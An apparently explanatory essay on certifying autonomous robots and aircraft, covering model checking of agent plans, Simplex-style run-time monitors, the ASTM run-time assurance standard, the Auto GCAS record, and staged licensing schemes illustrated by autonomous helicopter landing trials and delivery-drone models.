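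The model still predicts more separation than the simulator, which is the dangerous direction for an error. This matters little at 929 feet. But if the error were the same in a closer encounter, a predicted separation of 600 feet would be only 491 feet in the simulator, and a breach would have been proved safe.

More physical detail can also make a proof less general. A proof using an abstract model can cover both "intruder" and "no intruder" at every step. With a detailed model, it covers only the encounters its designers included, and in some of those the sensor may never detect anything. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

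The study is good evidence that model checking can find errors that simulation misses, but it does not show that an aircraft is ready to fly. It included no physical tests and assumed accurate sensors. It also assumed that a remote pilot could take over at any time, which is impossible with a submerged submarine.

### Gödel's theorem and the size of the search

Brutzman and his naval colleagues claim that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes proofs about rule-based missions impossible. If they were right, the Liverpool group's programme could not succeed, because an agent's plans are rules.

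A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, shows that if such a theory is consistent, is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then there are statements about numbers that it can neither prove nor refute.

The question about the submarine's three plans has four cases, and the table above settles all of them. The plans are not a theory of arithmetic, and the question is not a general one about numbers. An agent with *n* yes-or-no beliefs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of beliefs. If its goals and actions are also finite in number, so are its states. A search through them always ends, so a computer can decide every property of the kind described here, given enough time and memory.

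In 1936 Alan Turing proved a related result that does limit what software can check. He showed that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This applies to programs with unlimited memory, which might include an agent that could keep adding beliefs forever. But it only rules out a method that works for every program, so a proof for a particular program may still be possible.

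It also applies to the naval group's automaton, which generalises the Turing machine. The group avoids the problem by banning loops and setting time limits, and a rule-based program can avoid it by limiting its memory.

The practical obstacle to proof is the number of states a checker may have to examine. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs have about a million combinations, which a computer can check easily, but sixty have more than 10¹⁸, which would take over 36,000 years to check at a million per second. The checker may not need to examine every combination, because many may be unreachable and it can often merge states whose differences don't affect the property. Webster and colleagues cite earlier work by Clarke, Grumberg and Long, who used this kind of abstraction to check a program with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states. Proof can therefore still be feasible for a large program, but the savings depend on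 the program's structure, which is a good reason to keep the decision component small.

### False beliefs

Fisher, Dennis and Webster distinguish whether the agent makes the right choice given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate. They prove only the first. In one of their examples, a rescue robot may leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. This property still holds if the robot leaves because its sensors missed a survivor under the rubble.

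They defend this limit by arguing that no model of the real world is perfect, so no proof about what will happen there can be complete. They also argue that people judge one another similarly, regarding someone as acting safely if that person considers the available information and competently makes the safest choice. Aircraft certification assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas a checker can examine an agent's intentions in detail.

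This is an advantage over a human pilot, and it would help investigators determine whether the sonar or the plans caused an accident. It does less to protect other ships from a collision. A certificate for the 1,000-metre constraint has to cover what happens at sea, and the property proved earlier falls short in two ways.

A submarine with its sonar switched off would satisfy the property, because it would never believe that a vessel was near and so could never continue on course while believing it. The aircraft study partly addresses this problem by proving that the agent keeps polling its detection sensor, but it doesn't prove that the sensor's readings are correct.

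The property also takes effect too late. By the time the agent correctly believes that a vessel is within 1,000 metres, the submarine has already breached the constraint. At the speeds assumed earlier, it has to react when a ship heading towards it is still 5,000 metres away. A better argument would have three parts:

- The sonar detects every vessel by the time it is 5,000 metres away.
- Whenever the agent believes that a vessel is within 5,000 metres, it chooses to turn away.
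- The turn keeps the vessel at least 1,000 metres away.

Model checking can prove the statement about the agent's choice. The other two statements need evidence about the sonar, the traffic and the submarine's movement. The group used this kind of argument for a satellite that had to keep to a path. It assumed that the control software would bring the satellite back to the path and hold it there, and proved that the satellite would eventually believe it was on the path and continue to believe it from then on. Failed attempts at such proofs revealed several errors, including one that could make the agent try to move to two places at once.

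Probabilities can replace the assumption that sensors are always right. Webster, Fisher and colleagues added probabilities to a simpler control program in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). A proof could then set an upper limit on the chance of a breach, but the limit would only be as reliable as the detection rates used to calculate it, which have to come from tests.

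### Learned components

The agent's beliefs may come from a learned component. If a neural network recognises vessels in the submarine's sonar data, the agent receives only the network's answer, and a proof about the agent does not cover how the network reached it.

Extending the proof to the network is difficult partly because of its size. In a common design, each unit of the network either passes on its input (active) or outputs zero (inactive). A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive units. A checker can avoid trying each pattern by calculating limits on the output for many patterns at once, but these limits may be too loose to prove a property even when it is true.

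The other difficulty is specifying what the network should do, which a faster computer would not solve. The requirement "Report every vessel within 5,000 metres" describes objects at sea, but the network's input is sonar data, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the data that vessels produce. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for example that slight noise in a particular recording doesn't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover a ship that sounds unlike anything in the recordings.

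A proof covers only the program that the checker examined, so it no longer applies if the agent learns a new plan during a mission. Fisher, Dennis and Webster left learning and the creation of new plans to future work.

### Combining proof, simulation and physical tests

The group combines methods to address these gaps. Proof covers the agent's choices, mathematical analysis and simulation cover continuous control, and physical tests cover the hardware in its surroundings. Using one method can also reveal errors in another. In the aircraft study, the proof exposed a fuel error that simulation had missed, and the simulator exposed the unrealistic turns in the physical model. Physical tests would have shown whether either predicted distance was right for a real aircraft.

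A disagreement between two methods shows that at least one contains a mistake, but agreement is harder to interpret because the methods may share an error. The physical model took its turn rate from the simulator, so the simulator cannot independently check that rate. If the rate was wrong, both would now be wrong in the same way. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), describe keeping the different models consistent as an open question.

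### A roadmap for certification

The group's roadmap for certification divides a robot's behaviour into three layers. In the reactions layer, the robot responds directly to its surroundings, as when the submarine holds its depth. In the rules layer, it applies explicit rules such as the 1,000-metre constraint. The principles layer covers cases where the rules give no answer or following them would do harm. For example, the submarine might have to pass within 1,000 metres of one ship to avoid hitting another.

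Model checking is best suited to the rules layer, but regulators would first have to write rules that software can check. Existing standards are in ordinary language and rely on human interpretation. Under the roadmap, regulators would set priorities for the principles layer, such as putting people's lives ahead of the aircraft.

To find the missing requirements, the roadmap starts from how authorities license people. It considers what they test, what they assume without testing, which laws apply and when someone may justifiably break them, and how the equipment depends on a human user. The assumptions are the easiest to overlook. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, so no rule requires pilots to check, but an autonomous aircraft may have no sensor to detect it. Regulators would also have to specify how much work a system must do, or an automated air traffic controller could meet its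 safety requirements by grounding all aircraft, like the robot that never leaves the dock.

Webster and colleagues accept that the checking software, Agent JPF, would also have to pass a rigorous assessment before a regulator could rely on its results. Certifying one narrow decision at a time may be easier than certifying a whole pilot's judgement. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2020), offer a preliminary approach for a controller that selects a landing site.

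Even a successful application would not guarantee safety. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal judgement that a system is "safe enough", based on conditions that will change once the system is in use. They propose that the robot carry a model of its own components and another of the limits within which the authority certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot can infer a fault and stop relying on that sensor. They want the robot to detect when it is about to leave its certified limits and to act before the problem gets worse, but they don't expect it to recertify itself.

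## Certifying a monitor that can override the robot

A proof about a decision program no longer applies once the program changes, and it does not cover a neural network that supplies the program's beliefs. Some engineers would therefore leave the complicated software uncertified and certify only a run-time monitor and the simple backup it puts in control. If the backup always takes over in time, faults in the main software can make the robot work less well but cannot make it violate the constraint.

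Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this argument to components that learn from data. The company, which makes aircraft electronics, accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that a monitor around it can keep this from making the whole system unsafe. It adds that engineers should ideally verify the arrangement with formal methods.

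### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a main controller, which may be too complex to verify, and a backup controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify. The monitor determines which has control.

The monitor must override the robot before it breaks the constraint. A boat required to stay at least 1,000 metres from a ship still complies at 1,010 metres, but if it is approaching at speed, it can no longer stop in time. Simplex therefore uses a safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the robot within the constraint from then on. A state includes the robot's position, speed and heading.

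Let R be the safe set. For a state x, let N(x) contain every state the robot could pass through before the backup could take effect, if the monitor leaves the main controller in charge until the next check. The switching rule is:

- If N(x) lies entirely within R, the main controller keeps control.
- Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose the robot starts in R, with enough room for the backup to take over. Whenever the monitor leaves the main controller in charge, the robot will still be in R if the backup has to take over after the next check. Once in control, the backup keeps the robot in R. The robot therefore never leaves R, where the constraint holds in every state.

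This argument holds however the main controller chooses its commands, even if it chooses them at random. Developers can therefore retrain a neural network controller between missions without repeating the proof, as long as the hardware and the monitor stay the same. But N(x) has to include the worst command the main controller could give, so the monitor will sometimes intervene when the main controller was about to turn away anyway.

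### Stopping 1,000 metres from a ship

Suppose a robot boat travelling at 10 metres per second must stay at least 1,000 metres from a stationary vessel. The backup controller takes five seconds to act, then slows the boat by 0.2 metres per second every second until it stops. The sensor's distance readings can be wrong by up to 100 metres.

| Allowance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Required distance | | 1,000 |
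| Travel during the delay | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| Braking distance | 10² ÷ (2 × 0.2) | 250 |
| Sensor error | | 100 |
| Distance at which the monitor must act | | 1,400 |

The calculation assumes that the main controller keeps the boat's speed constant during the delay. If the controller could instead accelerate the boat by 0.2 metres per second every second, the boat would be travelling at 11 metres per second when braking began, and the monitor would have to act at 1,455 metres.

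The threshold also depends on the boat's speed. If the boat does not accelerate during the delay, the threshold is about 1,190 metres at 5 metres per second and 1,740 metres at 15 metres per second. A fixed threshold of 1,400 metres would stop a slow boat too early and a fast one too late.

Stopping is not a safe response at any threshold if the vessel keeps approaching. At 10 metres per second, the vessel closes a further 550 metres in the 55 seconds the boat takes to stop, including the delay. With the threshold raised to 1,950 metres, the boat would stop just as the vessel reached the 1,000-metre limit, and the vessel would still be approaching. Raising the threshold to 3,000 metres would only delay the breach by 105 seconds.

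Turning round can be safe. If the boat turns through a half-circle with a radius of 100 metres, the turn takes about 31 seconds and the vessel covers 314 metres. The gap closes by another 100 metres during the five-second delay. With 100 metres added for sensor error, the monitor has to act when the vessel is about 1,510 metres away. After the turn, the boat can stay ahead of the vessel indefinitely if the vessel goes no faster than 10 metres per second and there is open water ahead of the boat. If the vessel travelled at 12 metres per second, the gap would shrink by 2 metres every second.

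The robot submarine has even less margin, because at the speeds assumed earlier it has to react to an oncoming ship at 5,000 metres, exactly the detection range its orders require. If it were heading towards the ship and took five seconds to respond, the ship would be 4,940 metres away when the submarine began its escape and would pass within 988 metres. The monitor would have no time for a second sonar reading to rule out a false alarm. Certifying this monitor would require either a longer detection range or a lower maximum speed for traffic.

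### What the aircraft standard requires

Aviation has a standard for such monitors, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM is a standards organisation whose committees include people from industry and government. It lists this edition, F3269-21, which replaced one from 2017, as active. The standard was written for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems.

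The standard calls the general method run-time assurance. Its parts correspond closely to those of Simplex.

| Simplex | ASTM's term | In the boat example |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Complex Function | Software that steers the search |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Program that compares distance with the threshold |
| Backup controller | Recovery Function | Program that stops or turns the boat |
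| Limit the robot must not cross | Predefined Bounds | 1,000 metres |
| Point at which the backup takes over | Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold | 1,400 metres |

ASTM adds a separate switch and an input manager. The switch must always pass on commands from exactly one controller. The input manager checks data before the monitor uses them. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with each other and with known models of behaviour. For the boat, data showing a ship jumping 2 kilometres in one second should fail that comparison.

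The designer must develop the monitor, switch, input manager and backup to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, but the main controller does not have to meet that level. The designer must also measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ensure that the system detects and handles failures in its own components.

Another requirement is to calculate where the protection works. Let D_M1, D_M2 and so on be the conditions in which each monitor can reliably detect a problem, and D_RF1, D_RF2 and so on those in which each backup can keep the system safe. The protected conditions are then:

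D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Here ∪ combines sets and ∩ keeps only what they have in common. The system is protected only where at least one monitor and at least one backup work. For the boat, heavy rain might blind the sensor and a narrow channel might leave no room to turn, so both conditions would be outside D_RTA. The designer must ensure that the system is used only inside D_RTA. If there are several constraints, repeating the calculation for each would be sensible, because a monitor for ships and a backup for shallow water do not together protect against either hazard.

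ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. It also warns them not to use a monitor to make up for a poorly designed main controller. The standard leaves the false-alarm rate and the level of assurance to each aircraft's specification, so an operator cannot tell from compliance alone how often the protection will fail.

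One of ASTM's stated aims is to let developers upgrade the main controller after certification with few changes to the approval, which could help with robots whose software changes between missions. But when ASTM developed the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions, and a regulator still has to accept the resulting evidence.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

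The most substantial service record for monitors that can override the main controller comes from fighter aircraft with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when a jet is about to hit the ground. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as an example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the unassured main controller. Pilots are licensed but can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

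According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, US Air Force statistics attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service on F-16s in late 2014. It predicts collisions from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override it. The system returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

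Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would probably not trust a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, therefore says the system must activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The designers limited unnecessary activations by delaying the avoidance manoeuvre until the last moment.

The last moment to pull up depends on how the aircraft is flying. At a constant 200 metres per second, a jet that pulls up at 5 g loses about 130 metres of height coming out of a 30-degree dive, but about 480 metres from a 60-degree dive. If it first needs a second to roll its wings level, it loses another 100 metres in the shallower dive and 173 in the steeper one. A fixed trigger height of 650 metres would just cover the steep dive, but it would interrupt a pilot in the shallow dive with more than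 400 metres to spare. Calculating the height needed for each dive avoids most of those interruptions, but leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's measured position.

Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre over Arizona. The system rolled the F-16 upright and began to pull up, and the pilot regained consciousness and pulled harder. An unconscious pilot could not have responded to a warning. US Navy Super Hornets and Growlers still have a system that only warns, but the Navy wants to replace it with automatic recovery (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025). A robot submarine has nobody aboard to warn, so its monitor would also have to act rather than just warn.

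According to the latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli business said the system had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

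The counts depend partly on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the pilot would have recovered without help. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which have a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considered only one definite.

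Even the lower total is strong evidence that a monitor can take over from a failing controller in real flight and prevent a crash. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground, so even its developers expect some failures.

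The record also comes from aircraft whose main controller is a trained pilot, who rarely needs the monitor to intervene. Suppose a monitor fails once in every 1,000 interventions. If a robot's learned controller needed ten interventions a day, the monitor would fail about once every 100 days. A certificate for the monitor therefore needs a limit on how often the main controller may trigger it, so someone still has to test the main controller. The Simplex proof still holds, but it covers a monitor and backup that work as specified, and real ones sometimes fail.

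### Sensors, controls and a safe state

Avoiding the ground is relatively easy for a monitor because the ground doesn't move, a map can show it in advance, and climbing usually leads to safety. A robot at sea has to detect ships that no map shows and whose crews may change course. If the sonar misses a ship, the backup never takes over, so even a perfectly programmed monitor would fail, as carefully rehearsed mission orders do.

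The monitor may also depend on the component whose failure creates the danger. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at night off the island's east coast. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had radioed that his mission computer had malfunctioned and he could not see his flight path or tell his altitude. The jet did not have Auto GCAS, and its loss led Taiwan to press for faster installation.

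But the system might not have helped. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor pointed out that Auto GCAS takes its data from that same computer and cannot work if the computer has failed. His objection does not establish what would have happened on that flight, but any certificate should address which single failures could disable both the main controller and the monitor. On a submarine, for example, both might depend on the same sonar.

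A monitor must also be able to control the vehicle. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so adding Auto GCAS requires new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer. A monitor for a robot likewise needs a path to the motors or rudders that the main controller cannot block.

Finding a safe state is harder with several constraints. Suppose a boat is between an approaching ship and a reef. One backup avoids the reef by steering towards the ship, and another avoids the ship by steering towards the reef. There may be no course that avoids both. ASTM requires an arbitrator to choose between conflicting recommendations from different monitors, and a priority scheme for choosing between backups, but neither can produce a safe course if none exists. The designer has to calculate a single safe set for both constraints, and the monitor has to act before the boat reaches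 a position with no safe course. If that is impossible, somebody has to decide in advance which constraint the boat should break.

### Keeping the constraint without completing the orders

A monitor can keep a constraint by preventing the robot from doing its job. Suppose the boat's orders are to search an area whose nearest edge is 1,200 metres from an anchored vessel. The main controller drives the boat across the area towards the vessel at 10 metres per second. The monitor takes over at 1,400 metres, when the boat still has 200 metres of the area to search. With accurate readings, the boat stops at 1,100 metres, having passed through that last stretch without searching it. The takeover threshold for a boat at rest is 1,100 metres, so any further movement towards the vessel triggers the backup again.

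The boat could have searched up to the edge of the area by slowing down, because at about 5.4 metres per second or less it can come within 1,200 metres before the monitor has to act. The main controller has to plan for this, and a certificate for the monitor provides no evidence that it does. ASTM counts operation as safe even if the backup keeps control indefinitely, provided the system stays within its bounds. An aircraft might circle until it can land, for example, but the boat would not complete its search.

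Mission orders in the Naval Postgraduate School's form offer a partial solution. When the monitor takes over, the tactical level could report the outcome "constraint", and the strategic level would then move to the next goal the operator approved. This would keep the boat from repeatedly approaching the same ship and give the operator a record of how often the monitor had stopped a goal. A high number would suggest that the main controller was unsuitable for the mission, even if it had never broken a constraint.

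### Constraints that depend on meaning

The 1,000-metre limit suits a monitor because a sensor can measure distance. Household robots need other kinds of constraints, such as not handing a knife to a child. Such a robot may use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to choose its actions from camera pictures and spoken requests. To enforce the constraint, a monitor has to recognise the knife, the child and the handover, none of which is a quantity like distance or speed.

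Engineers could substitute a measurable rule, such as forbidding the robot to hold a blade within a metre of anyone less than 1.4 metres tall. This would stop the robot from using a knife to help a short adult or a wheelchair user, but would let it give a knife to a tall eleven-year-old. A monitor could therefore enforce the rule perfectly and still fail to do what the parents wanted. It would also need a reliable way to recognise blades.

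A second vision-language model could act as the monitor and interpret the scene much more flexibly, but it would itself be the kind of complex, unassured function that the monitor is there to control. ASTM's input manager can reject a corrupted picture or a value outside the permitted range, but it cannot establish that the person in a clear picture is an adult, so it would not solve the problem.

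Two models may also make the same mistake. Suppose the main model wrongly offers a knife in 1 per cent of encounters with a child, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of such errors. If the mistakes are independent, a child gets a knife in one encounter in 10,000. But if half of the main model's errors come from scenes that also mislead the monitor, such as a child seen from behind in an adult's coat, the rate is about one in 200. Testing the two models separately would not reveal this overlap, so testers would have to run them together on the same scenes.

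A fair test would pair each forbidden handover with a permitted one that differs in a single respect, such as the person's age or the object in the robot's hand. A monitor that blocks every handover would score 100 per cent on the forbidden cases and zero on the permitted ones. About 300 independent tests of forbidden handovers without an error would give 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 per cent of them. That figure would apply only to scenes like those in the test, and a home can contain objects and people the testers did not anticipate.

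The robot also needs a safe response after the monitor detects a problem. Stopping works for a boat near an anchored ship, but a robot that freezes while holding out a blade at a child's height is still dangerous. It might have to draw the knife back slowly and put it out of reach. The backup controller would then have to judge where the child can reach and whether anyone else is in the way, so it would no longer be simple enough for engineers to verify in full.

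## Licensing a robot in stages, as people are licensed

A robot needs judgement when a mission departs from its plan, and a monitor that enforces a distance limit cannot supply it. Navies develop that judgement in young officers by giving them a narrow duty, watching how they perform and then giving them a wider one. Several groups propose that robots should earn authority in the same way. A robot could then do useful work under a limited licence while its operators collect the evidence for a broader one.

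### Three conditions for trusting a subordinate

Brutzman sums up the naval group's project in the question "can qualified robots correctly follow human orders?" The group holds that a commander can trust a subordinate who is qualified for the duty, understands and acknowledges the orders, and recognises his or her own status, such as being lost or short of fuel, and it would apply the same conditions to robots.

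A sailor repeats an order back so the officer can check that it was understood, but a robot that sends back an exact copy of its orders shows only that the file arrived intact. A better test would have the robot report what it will do after each possible outcome, then compare those reports with the approved orders. Even this test would not reveal that the operator had forgotten to exempt the recovery ship from the 1,000-metre limit, an omission a sailor would probably point out.

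Recognising its own status is harder for a robot, because it can have faults it cannot detect. Suppose the submarine estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error of 1 per cent of the distance travelled. After ten hours at 2 metres per second, it has covered 72 kilometres and may be 720 metres from its estimated position. If it tracks that error, it can surface for a satellite fix before the error matters. Otherwise, it may search the wrong area and report success.

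To qualify, a robot would go through large-scale virtual testing, then field experiments, then exercises on a naval range. Virtual tests come first because they are cheap and a failure harms nobody, although there is dispute about how much they can prove. Both engineers and commanders would have to approve the robot. An engineer can establish that the sonar meets its specification, but the commander has to decide whether to send the submarine and answer for the result.

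In their 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues recommended that the Navy develop a formal process of this kind. It would resemble the qualification cards that sailors work through, with separate requirements for each class of robot. Testers would connect the robot's real hardware and software to a virtual environment, and reviewers would study its mission logs. The group also proposed four levels of qualification.

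| Level | What the robot may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Help save lives, in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Help save lives at long distance | Search and rescue |
| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint | Counter-piracy |
| 4. Operational standard | Use lifesaving or lethal force where opponents may deceive it | Protecting ships |

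Higher levels involve more distance, time and force, but not necessarily more skill. A robot that can follow a pirated ship for a week has not shown that it can manoeuvre beside a swimmer without injuring him, so a Level 3 qualification should not automatically include Level 1. The search-and-sample submarine has no obvious level, because it works far from its operator but uses no force. Approving each duty separately, as on a sailor's card, would avoid both problems.

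There is no public sign that the Navy has adopted the four levels or qualified a robot under them.

### Seventy-nine helicopter landings

Costello, Jewell and Xu came closest to a trial of this idea in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*. They judged flight records from an autonomous helicopter first as the Navy would judge a new aircraft, then as it would judge a pilot.

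The task was landing on unprepared ground, which the US Navy and Marine Corps allow only qualified helicopter commanders to do. Those pilots use a six-part checklist: size of the landing zone, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and engine power. Aurora Flight Sciences had built a decision program for the Office of Naval Research and installed it on a UH-1, a large utility helicopter. A laser scanner mapped the ground, and the program chose a landing spot and flew the approach. The flights tested every part of the checklist except elevation and power. A test pilot was always aboard and could take over.

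Costello and colleagues treated six flights at Quantico, Virginia, in the winter of 2017–18 as the developmental test, which checks whether a system meets its contract. The program had to find a clear circle 10 metres in radius, with another 10 metres free of obstacles around it and a slope of less than 3 degrees. The testers put equipment cases in the landing zone and drove a golf cart into it during approaches. To pass, the program had to make 25 landings without the pilot aborting any because it broke a requirement. It made 33 landings and broke off its approach when the cart appeared.

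The researchers chose the figure of 25 themselves, and it is a low standard. Even after 33 successes in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate for similar landings is below about 9 per cent.

The flights also exposed a weakness that the contract did not cover. Once the program had found an acceptable spot, it stopped looking for a better one. On one flight it chose a spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. The pilot overrode both choices, although the spots met every requirement.

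Fifteen more flights, in April and May 2018, served as the operational test, a test of whether a system can do its job in realistic conditions. Marines at Twentynine Palms, a base in the California desert, chose the landing zones, and the pilot judged whether the helicopter's decisions matched those of a qualified commander. The study reports 46 autonomous landings, although its flight table adds up to 47. During one landing, the dust was so thick that the pilot considered it a full brownout, in which crews lose sight of the ground.

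The program treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, including shrubs. A trained pilot would have known that the air from the rotor would blow some of them aside, but the program rejected landing zones that the helicopter could have used. On one flight to bring water to Marines in the field, the pilot had to land the helicopter by hand. On another, Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, but the program classed the sandbags as obstructions and picked a different spot.

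None of these decisions would have been unsafe. The helicopter stayed within its constraints but failed to carry out its orders, much like the boat whose monitor stopped it short of the edge of its search area. Costello and colleagues concluded that the helicopter would have passed the developmental test and failed the operational one. They showed the results to senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders, and the officers agreed unanimously that it had not shown that it could make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello and colleagues inferred from this that the Naval Air Systems Command would refuse a flight clearance. The command never ruled on the helicopter, which was built as a demonstration.

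According to the study, certification officials would need two kinds of evidence because they would have no qualified pilot to rely on. The first is a guarantee of what the system will not do. The checklist can provide this by setting limits within which the program may choose freely and beyond which it must revert to known behaviour. The second is a demonstration that the system can complete the mission when conditions depart from the plan. The helicopter provided much of the first kind of evidence but too little of the second.

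The verdict is convincing for this helicopter, but its instructions were partly to blame. The contract required a much larger clear area than a UH-1 needs. On one flight, the pilot took over to land nearer to a group of senior officers who were waiting to see the aircraft. Nobody had told the program about them, so its choice of landing site is weak evidence of its judgement. Every operational landing was also judged against the same pilot's opinion, although a committee of flight-test experts drew the conclusions. A fairer examination would give the program the information a pilot gets in a briefing and have several pilots assess each landing without knowing who or what had flown it.

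Costello and colleagues accept that judgement may one day become measurable. They point out that engineers in the 1920s and 1930s doubted that anyone could write objective standards for how an aircraft should handle, but such standards now exist. Costello took a first step towards measuring judgement in his dissertation, where he simulated 729 combinations of errors in radar and infrared sensors. He used the results to derive equations that predict how inaccurate an aircraft's picture of its surroundings will be at a given range. With a limit on that error, a robot could detect when its information is too inaccurate to base a decision on, which is part of the naval group's third condition.

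### Evidence-based licensure

A driver's licence records that an authority has enough evidence to let its holder drive certain vehicles on public roads. It does not certify that the holder will never crash. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) applies this idea to military robots. Tate, Grier and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. A robot's licence would state the missions, environments and way of operating that it covers.

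The authority would grant the license based on dependability cases. Each case consists of a claim, such as "the drone will not hit obstacles", the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The evidence can include proofs about the software, test results, the robot's record in similar conditions, and its developer's record.

Scoring the tests requires a standard of good behaviour that is independent of the robot. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle and compare its parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. The oracle can assess the robot's behaviour without identifying the best action in advance. For example, it is easier to recognise that a robot got stuck on rough ground than to choose a route for it. Some oracles would be programs and others human experts, like the pilot in the helicopter study.

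Their main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Wind pushes it off course and makes its estimate of its own speed less accurate, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. Its first licence might therefore allow it to fly only in light winds over flat ground. Later licences would allow stronger winds or obstructed ground, but not both at once, and the last would allow general operations.

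The separate step for the combination is sensible. Suppose wind can push the drone 3 metres off its planned path, and poor satellite reception between buildings can add another 3 metres of error. If the planned path always stays 5 metres from walls, the drone will pass a test of either condition alone but may hit a wall when they coincide.

The drone could enter service as soon as its limited licence made it useful, and data from the field would support a wider one. If monitoring showed its decisions drifting from the standard, the authority could recall it, narrow its licence or reset it to the state in which it entered service. This matters most for robots that keep learning. In the companion volume, Tate and colleagues argue that these robots will need continuous certification, because their performance and limits are unlikely to stay as they were at first approval.

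A good record can hide problems if the robot corrects its own mistakes. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787, in which a test for misaligned data from the aircraft's transponder became part of the software that handled the misalignment. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it, so the developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long recovery took. A licensing authority that ignored a run-time monitor's interventions would likewise not know how often the robot needed correcting.

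The framework leaves its hardest step unresolved. The paper reports finding little research on how to build such arguments in practice, or on how to combine licences for a robot's parts into one for the whole robot. Institutions are also an obstacle, because the military bodies that already certify safety operate largely apart from developers and other testers, according to a later summary by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

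### Permitted pairs of use and context

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a licence in the form of a list that regulators keep revising. Each entry pairs a use with a context, for example delivering parcels in a suburb. The paper compares this to drug approval, in which a regulator first allows limited uses under close supervision and broadens them as evidence from studies and monitoring accumulates.

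Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing uses models of the robot and its surroundings in the laboratory. In transitional testing, engineers put the robot into difficult situations under close control to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the robot does its real job within the permitted pairs, under monitoring that regulators relax as they learn more. This stage is also meant to find cases in which the robot does exactly what its designers intended but the users wanted something else, as the Marines with the sandbags did. A surprise at any stage can send the robot back to an earlier one.

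The proposal's worked example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot whenever it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot moving about below. At each step, the drone loses the connection with probability p₁ or, if it is disconnected, regains it with probability p₂. The team modelled the streets as a grid and used a model checker to find the flying strategy most likely to deliver the parcel without landing on the robot.

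At first the designers don't know either probability, so they assume the two are equal. On that assumption, the best strategy succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time. If trials show that the probabilities differ, the designers recalculate with the model. They might then allow the drone only in places where p₁ is at most 0.15. The suburb could meet that limit while the city does not, because concrete blocks the signal there. The designers could fit a better radio or put up more signal towers. They could also have the drone land only on rooftops, which removes the collision risk whatever the probabilities are but may leave the drone waiting on a roof until its battery runs down.

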